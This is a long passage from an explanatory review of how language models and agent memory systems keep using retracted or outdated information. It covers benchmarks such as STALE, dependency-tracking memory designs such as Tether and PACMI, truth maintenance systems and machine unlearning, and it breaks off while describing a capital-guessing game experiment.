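If a model has both a claim and its correction in its context window, forgetting can't explain why it keeps using the claim. The three-group task would measure this continued use directly, but nobody appears to have published a version with the text in the context window. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) has the closest design. It compares false, neutral and corrected text, but the models learn the text in training.

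The available evidence comes from experiments with other aims, and most of them don't separate three possible causes. Suppose the conference agent's window contains both the manager's 50,000 and the message that withdrew it. The agent may fail to notice that the second message concerns the figure, in which case it will also answer wrongly when asked directly whether the client named a sum. It may defer to a colleague who asks which venues fit "the client's 50,000", as it might have done if nobody had mentioned a budget before. Or the old figure may persist. The agent can then report that the client named no sum, and the colleague doesn't mention one, but the shortlist still fits 50,000 more closely than it would if the agent had never seen the figure. Only persistence matches the behavior of people who remember the correction and still blame the paint.

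### Changes that nobody announces

The most detailed evidence comes from STALE, a benchmark from May 2026 with 400 scenarios on over 100 everyday topics. In each scenario, a user states a fact about their life, then in a later session mentions something that makes it out of date, without pointing out the conflict. Unrelated conversations pad the history to as much as 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

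For example, a user who lives in Leeds and cycles to work might later mention unpacking boxes in a new flat in Bristol. In a Type I conflict, both remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In a Type II conflict, the change undermines a different fact that depends on it, such as the ride to work. Each scenario comes with three questions, which make 1,200 in total:

- *State resolution* asks directly whether the old fact still holds ("Do I still live in Leeds?").
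- *Premise resistance* takes the old fact for granted ("Which gym near my flat in Leeds should I join?").
- *Implicit policy adaptation* sets a task that depends on the current fact without mentioning it ("Suggest somewhere for dinner near home").

The table shows the percentage of questions each system passed, as reported in the developers' repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. "Recognised", "resisted" and "applied" refer to the three kinds of question, in the order given above. The last two rows show GPT-4o mini with a memory system added.

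| System | Type I: recognised | Resisted | Applied | Type II: recognised | Resisted | Applied | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 10 | 42.5 | 21 | 9 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
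| With LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| With CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, recognised the change in 92% of Type I cases but resisted the outdated premise in only 30%. It could usually work out that the user had moved but still recommended gyms in Leeds. Deference to the user explains this at least as well as continued influence does. Users generally know where they live, and a question about "my flat in Leeds" is some evidence that the user kept the flat. A model that had never read the earlier remark about Leeds might recommend the same gyms. STALE doesn't report a comparison with such a model, so its premise questions can't show that the earlier remark had any effect.

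The tasks that don't mention the old fact are closer to the question about the fumes. Qwen3.5 27B recognised 76% of Type I changes and applied 39%. But another model graded the answers by whether they showed awareness of the change, so a generic list of restaurants that used neither city would presumably have failed. A low score therefore combines answers that used the old fact with answers that used neither fact. Claude Opus 4.6 even applied more Type II changes than it recognised.

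STALE also tests implicit updates rather than explicit retractions, so nobody tells the model that the old fact no longer holds. GPT-5.4 recognises only 9% of Type II changes, and the simplest explanation is that it didn't notice most of them.

### From seeing the new fact to using it

To find out what went wrong, the benchmark's developers examined *attention* in two Qwen models, which determines how much each earlier word contributes to the processing of the current one. When the models answered correctly, attention from the question went relatively more to the new session than to the old one, especially in the middle layers. Attention from the new session to the old one was weak. The models therefore seem to have chosen between the two remarks once the question arrived, rather than reconciling them while reading. In human terms, this is more like selective retrieval than a failed update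 of a situation model. The evidence is thin, with at most 20 cases per group, and attention that accompanies a correct answer need not have caused it.

A similar problem appeared with LightMem, the best of the existing memory products tested. It retrieved the new evidence for about 78% of the direct and premise questions and 68% of the tasks. When it did, the model still failed 56% of the direct questions, 99% of the premise questions and 79% of the tasks. For the direct questions, the old record usually ranked first in the search results, which may have misled the model. But it ranked first in only about a quarter of the tasks, so ranking can't explain most of those failures.

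LightMem could also have resolved the conflict earlier, when it was storing the new evidence. Its search at that point retrieved the old record in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those records as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in the store with equal standing.

CUPMem, the developers' own prototype, makes that decision when new information arrives. A model extracts possible changes and looks for old records they might affect, even indirectly, so a house move also prompts a check of the commute. It then decides whether to keep each record, mark it as stale, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. When answering a question, the model can rely only on the records that survive, and the system blocks premises that contradict them. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

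Most of the gain came from recognising changes and resisting premises. GPT-4o mini still applied the new fact in only 32% of Type I tasks and 43% of Type II tasks, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. The old fact may have kept influencing the model after the system marked it as stale, or a weak model may make poor use of whatever is in its memory. Later results favour the second explanation. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMem with a larger Qwen model on some of the Type II cases, and it passed 85% of the premise questions and 75% of the tasks.

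That study also provides the newest scores, from September 2026, although they are not directly comparable with the originals. The researchers recast the Type II cases as episodes in which an agent leaves a team and returns after others have changed the plan. With an ordinary static memory, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% overall and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 22.1%. TRACE adds a check when the agent returns, first proposing events that might have invalidated a record and then verifying each one. It raised the scores to 88.8% and 54.4%. On the subset with the Qwen model, CUPMem was more accurate than TRACE (80.6% against 58.9%) but used about four times as many tokens. On a different benchmark, where the replacement was explicit, TRACE's check gave no consistent benefit.

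### Old values that compete with new ones

Models still make errors when a correction explicitly replaces the old information and they don't have to infer that something has changed. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to the same named items and asked only for the latest values, which appeared just before the question. Accuracy fell towards zero as the overwritten values accumulated, and the wrong answers were values that had been correct earlier. Telling the models to ignore the earlier input helped only a little.

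Psychologists call this *proactive interference*, when older material disrupts memory for newer material. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that it was more damaging than the reverse in all 39 models tested, whereas people learning word pairs usually show the opposite pattern. Over 97% of the models' wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty.

Old values do intrude into the models' answers, and deference can't explain these errors because the question doesn't presuppose an old value. However, the models fail the direct question, so they are picking the wrong value from many similar entries rather than using one they can identify as outdated. The effect also depends on many values having been overwritten, whereas the manager withdrew the 50,000 only once.

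Models do much better when they need a single updated fact from a short text. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) reproduces 2025 scores in which GPT-4o answered 92% of such questions correctly with 6,000 tokens of context, and 60% with 262,000. For questions that required several facts in sequence, the scores were 28% and 5%. These multi-fact questions resemble inference questions but are also harder in other ways, and the paper raises doubts about what the scores measure. A model may fail because it can't combine the facts, even if it has the latest version of each.

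### Keeping a first conclusion

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses invented words so that models can't draw on what they know of the world, as they can in a conversation about a fire or a budget. A conversation might establish that kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a kitylu, which supports the conclusion that Atool glows. Further facts, revealed one at a time, then confirm or defeat that conclusion. After each fact, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether Atool glows, and in many conversations it also judges whether the fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. Formal rules determine the right answers.

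The main comparison uses turns on which the model had just answered "yes". On problems with general rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time when the next fact supported its previous answer, but 3.5% when the fact overturned it. Two of the ten model configurations had almost no gap on these problems, and two others had gaps under 10 percentage points.

Sadhu and colleagues interpret the gap as confirmation bias, but a model that always answered "yes" would produce the largest possible gap without favouring its own earlier conclusions. GPT-5.1's gap was only about 25 points on problems about categories that inherit properties, so a habit of always answering "yes" isn't the whole explanation. Testing whether models are equally reluctant to revise "no" to "yes" would better distinguish the two explanations.

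Some models seemed to recognise the contrary evidence without acting on it. GPT-5 mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right revised answer for only 20.3% of them. This looks like persistence, but there are two reasons for caution. First, in ordinary speech a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so the two answers conflict only if the model applies the formal rules. Second, the models gave their verdict on the conclusion before they labelled the fact, so a correct label doesn't show that the model had recognised the problem when it gave the verdict. When the researchers reversed the order for five other models, most labelled far fewer facts correctly. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, fell from 97.0% to 26.4%.

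Qwen3 32B's gap on the problems with exceptions shrank from 67 points to about 1 when it could reason at length before answering. It may have needed the extra steps to work out what followed from the new fact. But GPT-5 mini, which also reasons before answering, still had a gap of 67 points. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have held on to their conclusions as firmly as the models did.

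### Giving way to a majority

Models can also revise their answers too readily. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open-weight models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers from six simulated peers, without reasons, and asked again.

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers disagreed with one another and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Peers who all gave the correct answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

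The design exaggerates this difference. In the mixed groups, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the correct answer already had the most support. Making the group unanimously wrong took away all three correct votes and put six votes behind one wrong option. Making it unanimously correct only added three votes to the leading answer. The rates with unanimous peers are a fairer comparison:

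| Model | Correct answers abandoned when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

As Qu and colleagues acknowledge, the remaining gap may reflect difficulty, because the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Their follow-up analysis allows a rough check using only those questions. When all peers agreed on a wrong option, the models switched to it in 56.8% of cases, only slightly more often than they switched to the right answer when all peers gave it.

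Asking the models to think step by step reduced the share of correct answers they abandoned for a peer's wrong answer from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made them less likely to accept a valid correction. A prompt to reflect and revise also reduced the share of valid corrections they accepted, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Both prompts made the models less likely to change their answers without making them better at judging which answer was right.

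A model's agreement with a retraction is weak evidence that it has weighed the correction. The agent may accept the manager's correction of the 50,000 figure because the manager spoke last, and accept the figure again when the next colleague mentions it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) studied models that gave up their positions in argument and lists several other causes that would produce the same behavior, including following instructions, losing track of earlier commitments and supposing something for the sake of argument.

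### Instructions to disregard

A retraction implicitly requires the reader to reason as if the claim had never appeared. People find this hard even when the information is true and they only have to set it aside. Once they know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested recent models for this bias on 90 everyday situations. In separate conversations, a model either estimated the probability of an outcome without knowing what had happened, or learned the outcome and had to estimate its probability from the situation alone. Only some of the prompts that revealed the outcome told the model to set it aside.

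With the instruction, all four configurations in the main test (versions of GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings) gave slightly lower estimates than in conversations without the outcome. So on average the models overcorrected a little instead of showing hindsight bias. Removing the instruction raised the estimates by 3.9 percentage points for Sonnet and by 0.9 for Gemini at the higher reasoning setting, which suggests that the instruction had some effect.

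Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, got a much less encouraging result with two older models. They gave the models 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave when the scenario mentioned neither. The table gives the average distance in log-odds of answering "yes". A distance of 0.7 means the odds roughly doubled or halved.

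| What the prompt asked | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' average preference for particular groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Some of that distance may come from the instruction itself. The blind scenarios apparently contained no such instruction, and telling the models to ignore race and gender made both of them more likely to say yes in general. The log-odds scale can also make small changes in probability look large. For example, a shift of 3.85 takes a probability of 99% to 99.98%.

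The two studies averaged shifts differently, which may explain much of the contrast. Jhang kept the sign of each shift, so an estimate that was too high could cancel one that was too low. Christian and Mazor averaged the size of each shift regardless of direction. A model can therefore ignore a fact on average and still give the wrong answer in many cases.

A model may also rely on a false claim that it has the knowledge to reject. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) added misinformation to questions that models could otherwise answer, and told the models to correct it. The models still followed the misinformation 31% of the time. Unlike a retraction, the prompt did not identify the false statement, so some of these errors may be failures to detect it.

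Christian and Mazor's most effective remedy was to give each model a tool for sending a redacted question to a fresh copy of itself, so the copy wouldn't see the information the model was supposed to ignore. The models mostly accepted the copy's answer, but they didn't use the tool reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it in only 24% of cases, and a third of those requests still contained gendered pronouns.

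A developer who knows about a retraction can redact the information in code instead. For the conference agent, the developer would start a new session with the client's other requirements and no budget figure. The developer would also have to leave out the earlier shortlist, because a model can easily infer the figure again from three venues priced at about 50,000.

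## How outdated records and their consequences persist in agent memory

Starting a fresh session without the old budget figure of 50,000 helps only if the memory store does not bring it back. The store may still contain the old record despite the manager's correction. Even if the agent corrected that record, it may have kept a price limit or shortlist based on the old figure.

### Notes that miss a change

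Some agents keep short notes and rewrite them after every session. Each rewrite can replace an old fact with the new one, keep the old fact, or lose both. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they rely on such notes, using 78 questions about facts that changed during a series of chats, such as where a friend had moved. In one condition, the model could read all the relevant chats when it answered. In the other, it read one chat at a time, kept notes of at most 300 characters, and answered from the notes alone. GPT-5.4 scored 92% with the full chats and 77% with notes, while GPT-4.1 scored 91% and 64%.

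Patel interprets the gap as a failure to keep facts current, but some of it may be ordinary forgetting, because 300 characters is only about 50 words and the test had no comparison with facts that never changed. In the failures that Patel quotes, the model had no information rather than the old value. For example, when asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it knew nothing about her.

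On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 68% when the history had about two chats, and 28% when unrelated chats brought the total to about 48. Raising the limit on the notes to about 7,150 characters left the score at 28%, because four wrong answers became right and four right answers became wrong. A sample of 25 could easily miss a moderate benefit, but lack of space does not seem to have been the main problem.

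Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on invented histories and rewarded it for giving the current value. Its score on the 78 questions rose from 7 correct answers to 13, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single training run. Patel cites a much larger improvement in an OpenAI evaluation, where ChatGPT's memory updated outdated context correctly 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024.

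An error can also stay in an agent's notes while the agent observes evidence against it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces two false claims through one run of an agent in a simulated building. The agent's notes placed it in the bathroom and listed an unknown substance in a metal pot. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next version of the notes had the correct location but still listed the substance. The claim about the substance remained after repeated observations of an empty pot, became vague, and finally disappeared without being corrected. Meanwhile, the location became wrong again, although the agent had not left the kitchen.

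It is harder to explain why the wrong location returned than why the substance persisted. Each rewrite of the notes used only the previous notes, the current subtask, and the latest action and observation. Once the notes gave the right room, either another part of them still implied the bathroom or the model made the same mistake again independently. Choi and colleagues chose this run after seeing the results, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often.

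They also compared several ways of training the model that writes the notes. The best one raised success on unfamiliar household tasks from 92.5% to 95.5%, but these scores don't measure whether the notes became more accurate. A fair test of accuracy has to count both the errors that remain in the notes and the true claims that are lost, because an agent with empty notes would have no errors.

### Old and new facts in the same search result

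A memory store that keeps every version of a fact doesn't lose the new one, but a search may return the old version along with it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the old version affects models' answers. They gave models numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. For example, an early statement might say that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one that Thomas Kyd did. Kyd then counts as the correct answer.

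In the first test, the researchers increased the amount of text the search returned from about 4 statements to about 34. The results always included the newest version, yet Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%. Most of the errors were on the 74 of the 100 questions whose answer had changed. For those questions, the results also always included the old version, and accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%. The extra text therefore made it harder for the model to choose between two versions it already had.

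The second test isolated the effect of the old version. For each of the 74 questions, the model received four statements. In one condition, these were the new version and three unrelated statements. In the other, the old version replaced one of the unrelated statements. This replacement lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 100% to 44.6% and the newer Qwen3 14B's from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 of the resulting errors, the models gave the old answer.

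Unlike STALE's premise questions, this comparison includes a condition in which the model never saw the old fact, so the old statement must have caused the errors. But the old statements mostly agreed with what the models had learned in training, while the new ones contradicted it. The models could use the new statement when it appeared alone, but adding the old one may have been enough to make them fall back on their training. An outdated budget for an unknown client might therefore cause fewer errors than these figures suggest. Repeating the test with invented people and places would measure the difference.

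### Conclusions that outlive their premise

Suppose that the agent has handled the budget record correctly and no longer lists 50,000. Before the correction, it had drawn further conclusions and saved them:

| Record | Reasons for it |
|---|---|
| Budget: the client has 50,000 | The manager said so |
| Price limit: the venue can cost up to 20,000 | The budget, of which the firm spends 40% on venues |
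| City: the conference should be in Leeds | (1) The budget, which rules out London, or (2) the client's email that most delegates live near Leeds |
| Plan: book a Leeds hall for 18,000 | The price limit and the city together |

If the agent changes only the first row, it will still book the hall. This resembles failed model updating in people, as when a reader stops believing there was paint but still thinks the owner was careless. Deleting everything the budget influenced would be too drastic, because the client's email is still a good reason to choose Leeds.

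Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores the reasons for each belief, called justifications, and uses them to work out what to believe after a change. It labels each record *in* (currently believed) or *out* (not currently believed). A justification can require some records to be in and others to be out, so it can express "believe the manager's figure unless someone withdraws it". If $J(r)$ is the set of justifications for record $r$, and justification $j$ requires the records in $I_j$ to be in and those in $O_j$ to be out, then

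$$\text{in}(r) = \bigvee_{j \in J(r)} \Big( \bigwedge_{a \in I_j} \text{in}(a) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{b \in O_j} \neg\,\text{in}(b) \Big).$$

In words, a record is in if at least one of its justifications has everything it needs.

*Truth-Maintenance Procedure* lists the steps the program follows whenever a record gains a new justification. Here the new record is the manager's withdrawal of the figure.

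1. The program adds the withdrawal and the reason for it, which is the manager's second message.
2. It lists every record that the withdrawal could affect, directly or indirectly. These are the budget, the price limit, the city and the plan. It temporarily clears their labels.
3. It looks for a valid justification for each record. The budget's only justification requires that nobody has withdrawn the figure, so the budget is out. The price limit depends on the budget, so it is out too. The city loses its first justification but keeps the second, so it is in. The plan needs both the price limit and the city, so it is out.
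4. If a record that stands for a contradiction is now in, the program traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and gives one of them up. That does not happen here.

The agent's records now indicate that it should look in Leeds and ask about money. A record that is out may still be true. The client may well have 50,000, but the agent's remaining records no longer support that figure.

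Clearing the labels in step 2 prevents records from supporting each other in a circle. Suppose the agent had also inferred from the price of the hall in the plan that the client's budget was probably about 50,000. The plan would then support the budget, the budget would support the price limit, and the price limit would support the plan. A program that only checked whether each record had a reason would keep all three. Doyle's system accepts only *well-founded* justifications, which trace back to something outside the circle.

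Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, instead labelled each record with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let $B$ be the assumption that the manager's figure is right, and $E$ the assumption that the client's email is right. The labels are then

$$\text{budget: } \{B\} \qquad \text{price limit: } \{B\} \qquad \text{city: } \{B\}, \{E\} \qquad \text{plan: } \{B\}.$$

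To find which beliefs hold without $B$, the program looks for labels with a set that does not contain $B$, and only the city has one. No labels need to change, and the program can still work out what the agent believed in March by adding $B$ back. It also records combinations of assumptions that contradict each other, so it never relies on them together. De Kleer had worked on finding faults in electronic circuits, where a program has to compare several incompatible theories about which part has failed.

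### Three systems that track dependencies in agents

Both methods require recorded justifications, but an agent's memory usually consists of sentences, few of which include the reasons behind them. Recent systems for agents differ mainly in where they get these reasons and what they do with a record once its reasons no longer hold.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, start from a memory in which the dependencies between records are already known. When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which records it replaces. The system labels those records *superseded* and then follows their links to other records. A record that depended on a superseded one becomes *needs verification*, and a decision that used such a record becomes *historical only*. Unaffected records stay *active*. The labels raise or lower a record's rank in later searches, depending on whether the question is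 about the present or the past. A separate step checks whether the question assumes an outdated fact.

On 300 questions about 100 invented cases, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact. Following the links contributed little. Removing that step raised errors from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$), whereas removing the check on the question lowered accuracy to 83%. Each case had only six old records and the search returned five, so the model could usually see the new evidence alongside the old records it affected. A larger store would better test whether the links matter.

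PACMI also lacks an important part of Doyle's method. If several paths lead to a record, it keeps the most pessimistic label. It would mark down the choice of Leeds because of the budget, even though the client's email still supports that choice. The 100 cases could not reveal this problem because they all had the same simple chain of three records.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that responds to a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool by immediately taking every record that depended on the old version out of use. It then tries to rebuild these records from sources that are still valid, and returns them to use only if they pass a set of tests. It would withdraw the choice of Leeds along with the other dependent records, but could then rebuild it from the email.

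Rebuilding takes computation, so the system selects which records to repair. It solves

$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \quad \text{with } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever repairing } i \text{ requires } j,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if it repairs record $i$ and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is the record's value, $c_i$ is the cost of repair, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Take the study's setting of $\lambda = 0.3$, and suppose that the price limit has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, and the plan a value of 3 and a cost of 5. Repairing the price limit alone scores $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, so it isn't worth doing. But the plan scores $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$ and requires the price limit, so repairing both scores 1.3 and is worthwhile.

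Six existing memory systems left between 70% and 94% of the affected records in use after such events. MemoRepair left none, but only because the researchers gave it a complete list of dependencies. After corrections in one set of tool-using tasks, it restored 45.1% of the candidates for repair. Attempting every repair restored 48.8% and cost about 1.75 times as much. After deletions in another set of tasks, MemoRepair restored only 5.1%, since most of the affected records could not be rebuilt without the deleted source.

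### Recording dependencies during a conversation

Users rarely supply a list of dependencies. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can extract dependencies from ordinary messages. Their simulated agent checks whether items such as software libraries are safe before deciding whether to publish them. Each check uses resources, so the agent saves the results.

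In one history, a library uses an AI model signed with a digital key. The library, model and key all pass their checks in session 1. In session 23, the user mentions that the issuer has revoked the key, and in session 29 the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent searches its memory for the library and finds the record that it passed, but nothing about the key. It relies on that record, which was true when written, and publishes a library that would now fail its check.

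A more capable model would not solve this. Suppose two stores differ only in whether they record the revoked key. If the search returns the same records from both, the model has no basis for deciding differently, even though publishing is wrong in one case and refusing is wrong in the other. It can avoid both errors only by repeating the check.

The researchers' system, Tether, records dependencies when they are easiest to see. When the model that writes the memory notes that the library passed, it also lists what that result depends on, which the user has usually just mentioned. Before each request, a simple program follows these links through the whole store. If anything a result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the program changes "passed" to "not settled" in the text the agent reads, which gives the agent a reason to check again.

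The main experiment used GPT-6 Luna and included 1,364 objects that depended on something that had failed. The agent published 844 of them (62%) with a memory of separate facts and 4 (0.3%) with Tether. Both memories used the same search and instructions, so Tether's links almost certainly caused the difference. Tether also needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Distrusting every saved result after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

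Without the links, the agent often published objects relying on an outdated "passed" record, even when its context window contained information about the failure. Among objects it judged from such a record without checking, it published 199 of 318 when that information was present and 645 of 657 when it was absent. Giving the model the entire store to read, both when writing and when answering, reduced the share of affected objects it published, but only to 25%.

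These results depend on users stating the dependencies in the same message that asks for the check. In a smaller experiment, some users stated them in a separate session. The table shows the share of affected objects that the agent published, and how often it ran a check. A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems.

| Memory | Same session | One check session earlier | Two check sessions later | Checks per object |
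|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts | 57.5% | 58.9% | 62.5% | 0.33 |
| Tether | 0.6% | 9.4% | 22.1% | 0.63 |
| A-Mem | 1.8% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.96 |
| Graphiti | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0.92 |

Tether got worse because it missed links. It recorded all the links that came with the check, 84% of those that came earlier and 66% of those that came later. The agent published 1 of 370 affected objects when Tether had the complete chain for the object, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A-Mem and Graphiti look safer in the last two columns of percentages mainly because the agent hardly trusted them and rechecked nearly everything. When the researchers told the agent to rely on its memory, it published 37% of the affected objects with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether.

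Missing links do more damage in longer chains. If each link is missing with probability $p$, a record $d$ links away from the failure loses its connection to it with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^d,$$

assuming that there is only one path. With 5% of links missing, that is 5% for a record one link away and 14% for a record three links away. MemoRepair was much more sensitive. Removing 1% of its links left 17.7% of the affected records in use, about what this formula gives for a chain of 19 links.

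The system must also record the original failure. The researchers replayed 24 real security advisories for software written in Go. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, the agent published 62% of the affected dependent objects with a memory of separate facts and none with Tether. But when the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, both memories left most of the vulnerable versions marked as passed, and the agent then published about two thirds of the objects the advisory directly concerned. When a weaker model (Qwen3.5 35B) wrote the memory, the failure rate for dependent objects in the main experiment was 30% with Tether and 78% with separate facts.

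### Deleting, overwriting or marking as withdrawn

Once the agent knows that a record no longer holds, it can delete the record, overwrite it, or keep it and mark it as no longer valid. The choice matters most when somebody asks about the past. For example, a colleague might ask in June why the firm reserved a hall costing 18,000 in March. The agent needs the old record to explain that everyone believed at the time that the client had 50,000 to spend.

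| Treatment | Question about the present | Question about the past | If the correction was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | The agent cannot reuse the old value, unless a derived record still contains it | The agent cannot answer | Someone has to supply the value again |
| Overwrite | The agent sees only the new value | The agent may give the new value as if it had always held | Someone has to supply the value again |
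| Mark as withdrawn | The agent may still use the old value if it can read it | The agent can answer | The agent can remove the mark |

The PACMI experiments included a method in which a model rewrote outdated records in place. It found the right record every time and correctly answered every question about the present, but only 42% of questions about the past. PACMI, which kept the old text, answered all of them. Overwriting is therefore a poor default for facts that change, unless the system keeps the earlier versions elsewhere.

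Marking a record as outdated carries the opposite risk, that the model will still use it. Poikarayil and colleagues told their models which statement was newer, and the models still often answered with the older one, so a label beside the old value is probably not enough. Keeping withdrawn records out of the context window is safer, unless the question is about the past. PACMI only lowers their rank. For questions about the present or with outdated premises, about a third of the records it returned were outdated or affected by the change. Some of these were unavoidable because each case contained only four valid records and the search returned five.

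Tether leaves the original record unchanged and recalculates at each request which outdated results to hide. When the researchers instead saved "not settled" permanently, the share of affected objects that the agent published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that wrote the memory read these labels as if they came from earlier sessions, and it more often failed to record new failures. Recalculating also makes a result usable again once its support is restored, just as Doyle's system can bring a record back in.

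The mark should also distinguish an update from a retraction. An agent that reads only "no longer valid" can't tell whether the client's budget in March really was 50,000 or the firm only believed it was. PACMI has a separate label for contradicted records, but its 100 cases contained only updates, so they didn't test that label.

Deletion is still the right choice when a user asks the agent to forget something private, but the agent must also remove the information from its summaries and plans. Zhao and colleagues point out that a deleted preference can survive in a summary the agent wrote from it, and that the system can reliably find that summary only if it recorded the summary's sources.

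## False and retracted information learned in training

When an agent keeps the 50,000 budget in a memory store, a developer can find the record and withdraw it. If the developer had instead trained a model on the manager's messages, no single record would hold the budget, because training changes many weights slightly. Those weights also help the model answer unrelated questions. Deleting the messages from the training files afterwards would not change the model.

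### Removing a claim or finding its source

In *machine unlearning*, developers train a model further so that it stops giving unwanted information, but the information often remains in the model. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), unlearned models retained about 13% of what the original model knew about a set of news articles. After the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save computer memory, the figure rose to about 54%.

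Rounding can undo unlearning because a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and the nearest allowed values are 0.3 and 0.4, both round to 0.3. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) proposes making fewer, larger changes, on the view that a specific fact depends on a small, identifiable part of the model. If the overall size of the update stays the same, restricting it to $|C|$ of the model's $d$ weights makes each change $\sqrt{d/|C|}$ times as large, or ten times as large if the developer changes 1% of the weights. Unlearning with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) mostly survived rounding. The score for remaining knowledge rose from 19 to 29 on news articles and fell from 31 to 25 on books. Developers can therefore remove some information from the weights, but they can't confirm the removal by checking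 that a record is gone.

One can also rarely tell from a model's weights where it learned a claim, and the model may learn a claim just as strongly from a doubtful source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that asserted false facts. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference to how strongly the models adopted the facts. The models were influenced more by whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. People, by contrast, trust a reliable journalist more than a discredited blogger if they know who the source is when they read the claim.

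Developers can train a model to name its sources. The method in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every training document an identifier and teaches the model to supply one with its answer. *DataDignity* (2026) instead works from outside the model, ranking the documents in a collection by how well they support an answer. The collection must contain the right document, and when several documents make the same claim, the best match may not be the one the model learned from.

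### A game that depends on knowing a capital

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a false fact in the weights affects decisions, and whether correcting the fact also corrects the decisions. They trained eight open models on text that repeatedly gave some countries the wrong capital, for example "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models read matching text with the true capitals. The models then took part in a guessing game that never appeared in their training:

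1. A program lays out eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others.
2. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The model answers from memory, without seeing the whole board.
3. Each card has its own pattern of seven correct answers. A fixed rule picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers.

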